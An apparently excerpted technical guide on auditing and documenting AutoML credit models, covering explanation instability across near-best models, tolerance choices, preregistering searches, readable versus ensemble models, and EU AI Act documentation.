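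Researchers have mostly studied such sets within one kind of model, such as decision trees. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to all the algorithms and hyperparameters an AutoML search can choose. If the lender's best error is 12.0% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, any pipeline in the search space with an error of up to 12.5% belongs to the set. Suppose 14 of the 80 candidates qualify. The full set is probably much larger, because the search tried only a small part of the space.

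AutoML produces many models that score almost equally well because it trains dozens of models on the same data, and a good optimizer tests many that score close to the best. It reports only one model or ensemble because its goal is the lowest error, however small the lead. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equally Good, Yet Different* that AutoML systems use differences between models when they build ensembles, but only to make the errors cancel out. The user never learns that the models explain the data differently.

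### Equal accuracy, opposite attributions

Suppose the loan data has two income columns, one for declared income and one for income paid into the applicant's account. The two columns agree for almost everyone. Three linear models use them differently. The table shows each model's attributions, in percentage points of risk, for an applicant with $40,000 in both columns, compared with a baseline of $60,000 in both.

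| Model | Effect of an extra $1,000 declared | Effect of an extra $1,000 paid in | Attribution to declared income | Attribution to paid-in income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| C | −1.0 | +0.5 | +20 | −10 | +10 |

The models predict the same risk for anyone whose two incomes match, so their accuracy is practically the same. They would predict different risks for someone who declares $60,000 and receives $40,000, but the test data may contain too few such people to affect the score. Yet the attributions show that only the declared income raised the applicant's predicted risk in model A, only the paid-in income raised it in model B, and the low payments into the account lowered it in model C. All these attributions are exact.

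Columns in real tables often contain overlapping information. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, for instance, the loan grade seemed to overlap heavily with the record of a prior default.

### How often the main input changes

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) measured how much explanations vary within an ordinary search. For each of 23 public datasets with yes/no outcomes, they trained a random forest with default settings as a reference, then ran auto-sklearn for an hour with accuracy as its only goal. For every model that beat the forest, they checked whether the forest's most important input, measured by average SHAP values, was among that model's top three.

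In about a third of the datasets, that input stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. In about another third, it dropped out in nearly all of them. An auditor therefore has to test each dataset rather than assume that explanations are stable or arbitrary.

An input can also keep its rank while its effect changes direction. In a heart disease dataset, the top three inputs kept about the same importance in most models. One of them was height, and its effect in several of the more accurate models was the opposite of its effect in others.

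The experiment has two weaknesses. A default random forest can be easy to beat, so some of the models that beat it may have performed much worse than the best. The SHAP values also came from only 50 baseline rows and 100 test cases, so sampling noise could have changed the ranking of inputs of similar importance.

Sharma and colleagues used simulated data to find out why some datasets are more stable than others. They created pairs of inputs that carried the same information with varying amounts of noise. When there was little noise, a model could shift credit from one input to the other without losing accuracy, but more noise made the inputs less interchangeable and limited this shift. In another simulation, an input's SHAP values could change sign without reducing accuracy only when other columns contained the same information.

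They conclude that attributions cannot shift in this way if all inputs are independent, but attributions can still shift among models that fall well short of the best score. Suppose default depends equally on two unrelated inputs. A model that uses only the first is as accurate as one that uses only the second, but their attributions do not overlap. A model that uses both inputs is more accurate than either, so a small tolerance around the best score would exclude the two single-input models. Comparing models with the best one instead of a mediocre reference therefore removes some of the disagreement.

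Analysts can exploit this freedom to get the explanation they prefer, so an auditor should find out how much of it a dataset allows. A quick first check is to predict each input from the others. If the other columns predict an applicant's declared income almost perfectly, the attribution for income could easily differ in another model.

The choice of algorithm also affects the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear models. A linear model's explanation gives an applicant's debt the same weight whatever their income, whereas a tree model's can give it more weight when income is low. If debt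 and income really do interact, more data won't remove this difference.

Woźnica and colleagues compared two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each Rashomon set, they found the input that appeared most often among the models' top few, and measured disagreement as the share of models that did not rank it there. If 12 of the lender's 14 near-best models have debt in their top three, and no other input appears more often, the disagreement is 2/14, or 0.14. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's disagreement was close to zero on most datasets, while H2O's was higher and varied more.

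The comparison partly reflects differences in measurement. The researchers limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they measured importance differently for its neural networks than for its other models. A disagreement of zero can also be misleading, because it only requires all models to have one important input in common. Debt could be the most important input in all 14 models, while postcode is second in half of them and unused in the rest.

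### Averaging the curves of near-best models

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, developed a way to show this variation for a single input. They use partial dependence curves, here applied to the predictive model and not to the search. If $\hat{f}_j^{(m)}(x)$ is the average prediction of model $m$ when input $j$ has the value $x$ for everyone, the averaged curve is:

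$$\bar{f}_j(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \hat{f}_j^{(m)}(x)$$

To draw a band around this curve, they repeatedly take a random sample of models from the set, allowing repeats, with each sample the same size as the set. They average the curves in each sample, and the band covers the middle range of those averages, for example 95%.

The study ran H2O on 35 datasets with numerical outcomes, for up to six minutes and 20 models each. A model qualified if its error was within 5% of the best model's. On six datasets only the best model qualified, so there was no band. On the other 29, the best model's curve was outside the band at an average of 34% of the points, and on 15 of those it was outside at more than 30% of the points.

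The clearest disagreement came from data on forest fires, where 21 of the 22 models were within the tolerance. The best model's curve fell slightly as temperature increased, while the averaged curve rose. Someone who saw only the best model would see a trend opposite to that of most models that performed about as well.

However, the band shows the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of the models. If the set has two members, the band stretches from one curve to the other, so the best model's curve is almost always inside it, even if the two disagree completely. If the set has 21 members and their curves are normally distributed around the average at a given point, the band extends only about 0.43 standard deviations to each side, and a typical member is outside it about two-thirds of the time. Cavus and colleagues found that the best model's curve was inside the band less often when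 a larger share of the models was near-best (a correlation of −0.53). They attribute this to greater diversity among the models, but the narrower band probably explains some of it.

*Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) extended the method to yes/no outcomes. On 29 datasets, the best model's curve was inside the band at an average of 32% of the points. By the same calculation, typical members of sets of these sizes would be inside at about 39% of the points, so the average is weak evidence that the best models were unusual. The gap was much larger for a German credit dataset with a set of 17 models, where the best model's curve was inside the band at only 3.6% of the points, compared with an expected 36%.

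Curves at different heights may still have the same shape. A model that predicts 5 points more risk for everyone has a curve entirely above the others, even though its predictions change with income in the same way. An auditor should subtract each curve's average, then plot every model's curve instead of a band.

The averaged curve is also useful for estimating the true relationship between a feature and the outcome. The extended study used 18 simulated settings in which that relationship was known, and the averaged curve was closer to it than the best model's curve in all 18. With the noisiest version of one formula, the average distance from the truth was 0.150 for the averaged curve and 0.232 for the best model's curve. A lender that wants to know how income relates to default should therefore prefer the averaged curve, although it doesn't describe the model that makes the lender's decisions.

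### Rerunning the search

To check the explanation of a particular decision, an auditor needs a distribution of attributions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has the raw data run an AutoML search, plot a histogram of the explanation across the resulting pipelines, and see where the reported value falls. For the lender, the steps could be:

1. Write down the claim to be tested, for example that debt added 15 points to a rejected applicant's risk.
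2. Recompute this attribution several times on the lender's own model with new random seeds, to measure the sampling noise that *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes.
3. Rerun the whole search, say 20 times, with the same data, search space and limits but new seeds. Keep the model that each search returns.
4. Explain the same applicant with each model, using one attribution method throughout, since two methods can disagree even about a single model. Keep the baseline rows and the scale the same too.
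5. Plot the 20 attributions, mark the reported one, and give the range alongside it.

Suppose the table also has a column for monthly loan repayments, and the 20 reruns give these attributions:

| Number of reruns | Debt | Monthly repayments | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | +12 to +17 | +1 to +4 | +16 to +19 |
| 7 | +3 to +6 | +12 to +14 | +16 to +19 |

The reported 15 points fall within the larger group, so the lender's model isn't unusual. The auditor could report that debt added 15 points in the model in use and between 3 and 17 points in repeated searches. The average of about 11 points would be a poor summary, because it lies in the gap between the two groups. But the two columns together received 16 to 19 points every time, so the lender can safely tell the applicant that existing loans and their repayments raised the risk.

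*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions don't prove that the models work differently. To check whether they do, the auditor can lower the applicant's debt in each model's input, leave the repayments unchanged, and see which predictions fall.

Twenty reruns can miss rare results. If debt raises the risk in all 20, it might still not raise it in up to about 14% of searches (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even if the lender's search was like the auditor's, its value would be the highest or lowest of the 21 about 10% of the time, so an unusual reported value doesn't prove wrongdoing. If the reported value is unusual, the auditor should ask whether the lender used different software or hardware, and whether the search record lists every search that was started.

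For some applicants, the decision itself may change. Woźnica and colleagues' software reports ambiguity, the share of cases in which at least one near-best model disagrees with the best model's decision. If this happens for 160 of the 2,000 test applicants, the ambiguity is 8%. For these applicants, a range of attributions leaves out the more important fact that a near-best model would have made the opposite decision.

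Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained image classifiers on five medical datasets. They trained 50 copies of each network, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the most stable case and 50% in the least stable.

The lender's search takes an hour, so 20 reruns take 20 hours. If that takes too long, the auditor can explain the applicant's prediction with the 14 near-best candidates from the original search, provided that the lender kept those models. These candidates show which models the lender could have used, but not what the search tends to return, which takes reruns to find out. The auditor must also choose a tolerance for counting a model as near-best, which reruns don't require.

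### Choosing the tolerance

A wider tolerance usually gives a wider range of explanations. Ewald, Cavus and their colleagues all use 5%, a common choice in this research, but which models qualify depends on the score it is applied to. For the lender, 5% of the 12.0% error rate is 0.6 points, so models with error rates up to 12.6% qualify. If the lender instead uses its 88% accuracy, 5% is 4.4 points, so models with error rates up to 16.4% qualify, including the logistic regression with its 14% error rate.

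In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles*, the Rashomon set (the models that perform nearly as well as the best one) included every model H2O trained for 11 of the 29 datasets with yes/no outcomes. On one of these datasets, the best model had an AUC of 0.531, so a model with an AUC of 0.505 would have qualified, although it is hardly better than guessing. Readers can learn little about the data from explanations of such models.

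Lockfisch and colleagues set their tolerance at the smallest accuracy gap from the best model that a statistical test could detect at the 95% level. In their main experiments, the test distinguished only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. But the test can't detect large differences in small datasets, so this method can admit poor models. On the breast ultrasound images, accuracies differed by up to 16% within one group, and none of those models failed the test.

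The lender can use a more sensitive test because all its candidates made predictions for the same 8,000 loans. Suppose the winner got 960 wrong and another candidate got 1,000 wrong. If they shared 880 of those errors, the winner alone got 80 loans wrong and the other candidate alone got 120 wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). If they shared only 600, the split is 360 to 400, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). With this test, the lender would therefore exclude a candidate with 1,000 errors if most of them matched the winner's, but admit one with the same number of errors if fewer matched.

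A tolerance can also express how much accuracy an organization is willing to give up. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) recommends that companies looking for a less discriminatory model set the highest tolerance possible, but warns that they should be comfortable with a model that loses that much accuracy. This kind of tolerance suits an auditor who asks whether the lender could reasonably have used another model, while a statistical test is better for checking whether the winner's lead was real.

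The auditor should choose the tolerance before looking at the attributions, then also report the results for a smaller and a larger one. Woźnica and colleagues found that disagreement increased with the tolerance in both AutoML systems. If the range of attributions to debt is about the same at 0.2, 0.5 and 1 point, the exact choice matters little. Trying several tolerances also helps because the best score is probably slightly inflated by selection, which makes the set of models within the tolerance too small.

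### Candidates that don't represent the alternatives

A histogram of the lender's 14 near-best candidates includes only models the optimizer tried. If 11 of them are boosted trees with similar settings, they may all give debt about 15 points, but that is closer to one piece of evidence than eleven. The optimizer may have tried few neural networks only because its first one did badly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pipelines an auditor explores may not be representative, and suggest using knowledge of the field to guide the search.

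Ewald and colleagues instead drew 8,000 random settings for each algorithm, to avoid favoring any algorithm or region. Testing them all would usually take too long, so they developed a search method that concentrates on settings that might or might not be within the tolerance. On average, it identified the members of the set more accurately than ordinary Bayesian optimization, which looks for the single best model.

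They also showed that an auditor who studies only one algorithm can miss models that rely on an input to a different degree. In data on whether criminal defendants reoffend, they measured the importance of having no prior offences on a scale where each model's most important input scores 1. In a set of only decision trees, this input scored near 0 or near 1 in most models. In the set that covered several algorithms, it scored between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models.

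Even random sampling depends on someone's choice of algorithms and of the range for each setting. Doubling the number of boosted-tree settings in the sample would double their weight in the histogram. So if 11 of 14 models rank debt first, that doesn't mean debt has a 79% chance of being the main reason. The auditor should plot each algorithm separately and report the lowest and highest values, a range that trying more models can widen but not narrow.

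### Preregistering the search

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a plan before seeing the results. Sharma and colleagues suggest it for AutoML, provided the plan covers the full range of models and hyperparameters. The lender's plan would fix the data version, search space, score, seeds, stopping rule and number of searches. It would also specify the attribution method, the baseline data and the rule for choosing the final model.

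Preregistering a search is easier with AutoML than by hand, since the configuration file already contains much of the plan. The lender could deposit the file's hash with an outside party, and the auditor could later check it against the search record. A match would show that nobody picked the model for its explanation, as long as the lender hadn't run trial searches before depositing the hash. Preregistration wouldn't make the explanation more stable, because the search would still return one of many near-equal models.

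A plan is harder to write for an agent, which has no fixed list of choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which language-model agents analyzed a fixed dataset. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from their analyses did not fit a list of choices written in advance, and in one example a choice that was not on the list changed the conclusion. The lender can still preregister the prompt, the language model, the data and the number of runs, then treat each new session as a rerun.

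Agents can differ a great deal between sessions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents given different language models and analytic preferences reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on one set of stock-market data. Most of the variation in their results came from a few choices of method, and agents that made the same choice got similar results. Both experiments tested hypotheses rather than building predictive models, but an auditor can also compare results by choice of method. If the attribution to debt varies between sessions, grouping the pipelines by how they handled missing incomes or defined debt may show which choice matters.

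### Whether the explanation need only fit the deployed model

The lender could reply that none of this matters to a rejected applicant, because only candidate 17 was used for the decision. If debt added 15 points in candidate 17, that is the correct explanation, even if every other model would have given a different one.

This is right when explaining a past decision. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. Prior convictions account for 38% of the assessment in one model, and age accounts for 42% in the other. Each explanation is correct for its own model, so the defendant should get the explanation for the model the court used. An average of the two would not describe how either model produced its rating.

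The reply doesn't cover claims that go beyond that model. If the lender says that debt causes people to default, or that the data meant it had to rely on postcodes, then models that perform almost equally well but rely on different features are evidence against the claim. The reply also doesn't cover advice about the future. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying down a large debt, but meanwhile the lender retrains its model and the new one relies on monthly repayments instead. If the repayments haven't changed, the applicant may be rejected again, even though the original explanation was true.

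The lender should therefore explain the decision with the deployed model and use the reruns to decide what else it can say. In the example, it can truthfully tell the applicant that debt added 15 points. If it also advises the applicant to reduce the debt, it should mention the repayments too, because they mattered more than debt in seven of the 20 reruns.

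## Deciding whether a simpler model would do

The lender could avoid much of the difficulty of explaining a stacked ensemble by using a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression with a few inputs. People usually object that readable models make more mistakes. The difference in error depends on the dataset, and the lender can measure it.

### Readable reasons or fewer mistakes

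In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should design readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin writes that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends that they aim for one as accurate as the black box, and it expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary. It also counts proprietary models as black boxes, which would include a logistic regression that a lender kept secret.

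Accuracy also protects people. If a readable model gets 14% of loan decisions wrong and the ensemble 12%, the readable model makes 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. The lender would refuse some of those people loans they could have repaid, and a clear reason would do little to make up for that. It would give others loans they could not repay.

The ensemble's measured lead over a readable model may not be real. People are more likely to notice a leaked column in a model with five inputs than in a stack of 60 fitted models, so some of the lead could come from an undetected leak.

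If a readable model is as accurate as the ensemble, both sides should prefer it. Such a model may well exist when many different models score about equally well, but the lender has to look for it. The two sides disagree only about datasets where the best readable model is clearly less accurate.

### Counting the decisions that would change

A difference in an overall score is hard to weigh against readability. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, the stack's AUC was 0.014 higher than a random forest's, which meant catching six more defaults out of 1,422. The lender should therefore tune the readable models as carefully as the others, then compare the models' decisions on the same folds. The table shows invented results for the 2,000 test loans, with each model's cutoff fixed beforehand.

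| Borrower's outcome | Only the ensemble is right | Only the readable model is right | Net gain from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 36 | 18 | +18 |
| Defaulted | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Total | 56 | 40 | +16 |

The models disagree about 96 loans, and the ensemble is right about 16 more than the readable model. If both are wrong about another 200, their error rates are 12.0% and 12.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ensemble's net gain of 16 runs from about −3 to 35 loans, so the ensemble may be no better.

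The rows show who would be worse off with a simpler model. Here the ensemble would approve 18 more people who repay, but also two more who default. These counts leave out the applicants the lender rejected, because a table of past loans contains only approved applicants and nobody knows which of the others would have repaid.

### What TabArena suggests about the cost

Before running this comparison, the lender can get a rough idea of how much accuracy a simpler model would lose from TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected the benchmark's 51 datasets by hand from 1,053. Several of these researchers also develop AutoGluon or TabPFN, two of the systems the benchmark ranks.

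TabArena uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two models meet on the same split of a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula that links the ratings $R$ of models $m$ and $j$ to the chance that $m$ wins:

$$P(m \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_m)/400}}$$

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. The latest ratings that include readable models come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the leaderboard on June 10, 2026. Each single-algorithm entry in this table is an ensemble of several tuned versions of that algorithm, except TabPFN-3, which ran with default settings.

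| Model | Elo | How often AutoGluon should beat it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5, four hours | 1,695 | – |
| TabPFN-3, a pretrained network | 1,673 | 53% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,433 | 82% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,272 | 92% |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 95% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 99% |

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one curve for each input and a limited number of surfaces for pairs of inputs, so a person can plot the whole model. It is the strongest readable model in the table, though boosted trees should beat it about 72% of the time.

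A model can win by a tiny margin, so the ratings don't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Erickson and colleagues also report how far the lowest error on each dataset was below a given model's error. In their 2025 results, the average was 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 30.6% for linear models. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, a 14.4% lower error would mean an AUC of 0.914. The 14.4% figure overstates the accuracy lost by choosing an EBM, because the best model differs between datasets and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Versions of the EBM came first on two of the 51 datasets.

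The EBM's figures may also be slightly too favorable, because they come from an ensemble of tuned versions. The ensemble is still a sum of curves if the software averages log-odds, but not if it averages probabilities. Without the ensemble, the EBM's rating in 2025 was 56 points lower, and even that version averaged eight copies trained on different folds.

A lender that needs boosted trees may still be able to drop the ensemble. In September 2026, an ensemble of tuned versions of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, rated only 12 points above the best single version, so it should beat that version 52% of the time. A LightGBM ensemble should beat the best single LightGBM model 56% of the time. Neither single model is readable, but each has far fewer parts to record and explain than an ensemble.

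### Pretrained models such as TabPFN

The September ratings come from *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company that develops TabPFN. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. The user gives it the training table together with the new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without tuning.

TabPFN-3.5 was rated 1,866, compared with 1,737 for AutoGluon 1.6 and 1,404 for the LightGBM ensemble. At those ratings it should beat AutoGluon about 68% of the time, and it took a fifth as long to run. A version that does more computation for each prediction was rated 1,910. The report doesn't list any readable models. Its ratings aren't comparable with those from June, because each rating depends on which other models are included. LightGBM's rating fell from 1,532 in 2025 to 1,404, probably because stronger models were added.

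These results are for random splits, which may not suit a lender with returning customers and future applicants. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for new groups or later dates. The pretrained models available then did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than conventional models on large tables and new groups. Jäger and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on large tables, new groups and later dates. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, though, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other models for new groups and later dates.

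Replacing a stack with TabPFN gives an auditor fewer components to list but doesn't make the model readable. The network has 220 million parameters, averages the outputs of eight passes by default, and uses the whole training table for every prediction.

### Searching for accuracy and simplicity together

The simplest way to get a readable model from an automated search is to allow nothing else in the search space. The lender then learns which readable model is best but not what a little more complexity would buy. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, instead search for several compromises at once. They score simplicity with three numbers, each between 0 and 1, where lower is simpler:

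- **Inputs used:** the share of inputs that can change the prediction.
- **Interactions:** the share of pairs of inputs that interact. If debt interacts with income and income with employment, the score counts debt and employment as a pair too.
- **Effects without a fixed direction:** the share of inputs that the model uses without a guarantee that raising them always pushes the prediction the same way.

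Suppose a loan model uses five of 20 columns. Two of the five interact with each other, and one has an effect with no fixed direction. The model scores 5/20 = 0.25 for columns used, 1/190 = 0.005 for interacting pairs, and 1/20 = 0.05 for columns with no fixed direction.

The search tries to minimize the estimated error and all three scores. Usually no single model is best on all four measures, so the software returns the models it could not improve on one measure without worsening another. Each candidate has ordinary hyperparameters and a grouping of the inputs that determines which inputs the model may use, which may interact and which must affect the prediction in a fixed direction. The search is evolutionary, so the software makes new candidates by mixing and mutating the best ones.

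In one example, the task is to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 measurements. The table includes three of the 16 models that the joint search returned, all made of boosted trees. The scores are converted back to counts.

| Model | AUC | Inputs used | Interacting pairs | Inputs without a fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees tuned for accuracy alone | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
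| Joint search, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | about 380 | 31 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | about 20 | 72 |
| Elastic net, a linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint search, five inputs | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint search, one input | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the inputs from 72 to five lowered AUC by 0.037. Since those five don't interact, five curves show everything the model does, even if it contains hundreds of trees. The linear model lowered AUC by only 0.021, but a reader would have to follow 57 weights.

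Schneider and colleagues also ran the search ten times on each of 20 datasets. On average, it found a model at least as good as the tuned EBM on all four measures, and better on at least one, in 46% of runs. It did the same against boosted trees tuned for accuracy in 40% of runs and against the elastic net in 30%. The scoring put the EBM at a disadvantage because it counted every EBM as using all inputs, none of them with a fixed direction. The software could not guarantee a fixed direction, so the scoring did not count one even if the curve for income, for example, happened to slope steadily downwards.

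The three scores describe a model's structure, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low scores can still be complex. The scores are still useful in lending, where models must often follow a rule such as "more income never raises the risk". A lender choosing among 16 models should use cross-validation to pick one and keep the test loans for the final comparison.

### Training a small model to imitate the ensemble

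Distillation trains a small model on the ensemble's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. The lender collects the ensemble's out-of-fold risk for each of the 8,000 training loans and fits a small model, such as a tree with ten leaves, to those risks. The ensemble can also label people whose outcomes are unknown, such as rejected applicants, which gives the tree more training data. The lender then tests the tree against the true outcomes of the 2,000 test loans.

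Training a simple tree on an ensemble's predicted risks can work better than training it on outcomes, because outcomes are partly luck. Suppose ten loans end up in the same leaf and each has a true risk of 30%. The share that default has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a tree trained on outcomes could easily put the risk at 10% or 50%. If the ensemble predicts about 30% for each loan, a tree distilled from those predictions will also put the risk at about 30%.

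The tree also copies the ensemble's mistakes, including any that come from leaked data. To see whether distillation is worth the trouble, the lender should train a second tree of the same size directly on the outcomes. If the ensemble gets 12% of cases wrong, the distilled tree 13.5% and the ordinary tree 14%, distillation has closed a quarter of the gap between the ordinary tree and the ensemble.

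The lender can present the tree as the explanation of its decisions only if the tree makes them. Suppose the tree agrees with the ensemble on 95% of the 2,000 test loans. If the lender keeps using the ensemble, then in 100 cases the tree explains a decision the lender didn't make. Even in the other 1,900, the tree might show short employment as the reason for a rejection that the ensemble based on debt. Once the lender deploys the tree, an applicant's path through it is the reason for the decision, and agreement with the ensemble no longer matters. If the tree agreed with the ensemble every time, the lender would have no reason to keep the ensemble.

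### Feeding explanations to the meta-model

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) keeps the ensemble but gives the meta-model each base model's Shapley values instead of its prediction. With three base models and 20 columns, the meta-model has 60 inputs, such as the Shapley value of debt in the neural network.

XStacking was compared with ordinary stacking on 17 classification and 12 regression datasets. With boosted trees as the meta-model, it was at least as accurate on 14 of the 17 classification datasets. With a support vector machine, it was at least as accurate on 16 of them and did better on 11 of the 12 regression datasets. Accuracy rose by 2.6% on a census dataset and 5.9% on a vehicle dataset.

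Some of this gain may have little to do with explanations, because three predictions contain much less information about an applicant than 60 attributions do. A fairer baseline would be a stack like AutoGluon's, whose upper layer also receives the original columns.

The results don't support Garouani and colleagues' claim that XStacking is "inherently explainable". Boosted trees and support vector machines are as hard to read as before, and their inputs are now harder to understand. For example, an explanation of the meta-model might be that the neural network's attribution to debt added 4 points of risk, which is an attribution of an attribution. The evidence for explainability is a qualitative check that the important inputs matched what experts would expect, and an ordinary stack might also pass it.

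A linear meta-model would fit the claim better. If it weighted the trees' attributions by 0.5 and the network's by 0.3, and the trees attributed 12 points of risk to debt and the network 21, debt would contribute 6 + 6.3 = 12.3 points to the final risk. An applicant could check that sum, but not how the base models arrived at 12 and 21.

### When readable members make an unreadable whole

An ensemble can be hard to interpret even if a lender builds it only from small trees or linear models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show why. They studied how much computation it takes to answer exact questions about a decision, such as whether an applicant's debt and income alone guarantee a rejection, whatever the other inputs are, or how few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision.

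For one decision tree or one linear model, a computer can answer both questions quickly. For an ensemble whose members vote, no method can answer them quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Making the members smaller doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining the votes.

With linear models, two members are enough to cause the problem. The proof uses the classic hard puzzle of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. One linear model can check that a sum is at least the target, and another that it is at most the target. Each check is easy, but finding a selection that passes both means solving the puzzle.

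Most of the questions take less computation when there are fewer trees, because the work grows roughly as $m^k$ for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations of leaves, which a computer can go through in moments. The lender's candidate 17 has 300 trees of depth six, and if each has 64 leaves, the number of combinations has 542 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. That advice is about computing time, and a person may find even one deep tree impossible to follow.

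The proofs also cover exact Shapley values. They are consistent with the rule that a weighted ensemble's attributions are the average of its members', because that rule applies to an average of predicted risks and the proofs concern the final vote. The proofs describe the worst case, so a particular ensemble may be easier to explain. They don't cover stacks with a trained meta-model.

### Readable models with unreadable inputs

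Even a logistic regression with four inputs is hard to understand if one of them is a constructed feature, such as a group's default rate. Tracing attributions back through the preparation steps helps only partly. The lender should therefore hold the whole pipeline to the same standard of readability as the model. It can forbid constructed inputs that a loan officer could not work out from the application form, rerun the search, and count any lost accuracy as a drawback of the readable model.

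### A rule for choosing

The lender can now turn the comparison into a rule:

1. Before looking at the test results, set the smallest net gain that would justify a less readable model, for example ten better decisions per 1,000 applicants. If a missed default and a wrongful rejection do different amounts of harm, weight them accordingly.
2. Rank the candidates by readability, perhaps a short tree, an EBM, a single set of boosted trees and the full ensemble.
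3. Start with the most readable, and move to a less readable one only if the whole confidence interval for its net gain is above the limit.

In the example with 2,000 test loans, the ensemble's net gain is 8 decisions per 1,000, with an interval from about −2 to 18, so the lender should use the readable model. With 20,000 test loans and the same proportions, the interval would be 5 to 11. The ensemble would then clearly be more accurate, and the choice would depend on the minimum gain the lender requires. A lender persuaded by Rudin might require a gain of 10 or more and keep the readable model, while one that cares most about avoiding mistakes might require 3 and choose the ensemble.

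The rule keeps the readable model unless there is enough evidence that the ensemble is better, so a small test set favors the readable model. A lender that thinks this harms applicants too much can test on more loans. Either way, it should report the result as a count that anyone can judge: per 1,000 applicants, the ensemble would change 48 decisions, 28 for the better and 20 for the worse.

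## Writing the documentation for regulators and affected people

Whichever model the lender chooses, somebody has to document why it was built that way. The only reason an automated search gives for each choice is that the winning pipeline had the best score. Regulators, bank examiners and applicants usually want a different kind of reason. Suppose the search filled in missing incomes with the median because this raised validation accuracy from 0.878 to 0.880. The increase explains why the software selected the median, but it doesn't show whether the median is suitable for people who leave their income blank.

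The documentation has to explain how each choice came about and give the grounds for using the result. The search record can supply the explanation and some of the evidence for using the result, but a person has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system, has to draw up technical documentation. A lender that builds its own model with AutoML software will usually be the provider. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents as they stood before amendments in July 2026. They include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Software can fill in some of the list:

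| Required content | What software can fill in | What a person has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions, hardware and computing resources | Nearly everything | A check that these versions are in use |
| Development steps, including third-party tools | Steps inside the search | Work done outside it |
| Key design choices and their rationale | The choices, the alternatives tried and their scores | Why each choice is acceptable for these applicants |
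| Origin and cleaning of the data | File hashes and cleaning steps | How the lender got the data, and why values are missing |
| Tests, with dated and signed reports | Scores and logs | The signature of the person responsible |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Error rates, if the data identifies the groups | Which groups to compare |
| Appropriateness of the performance metrics | The metrics' names | Why they suit the decision |

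The last row is easy to overlook in an automated search. The software may have maximized accuracy only because that was the preset objective. If approving a borrower who defaults costs the lender ten times as much as rejecting one who would have repaid, accuracy is a poor measure of what the lender wants, and every choice the search made depends on it.

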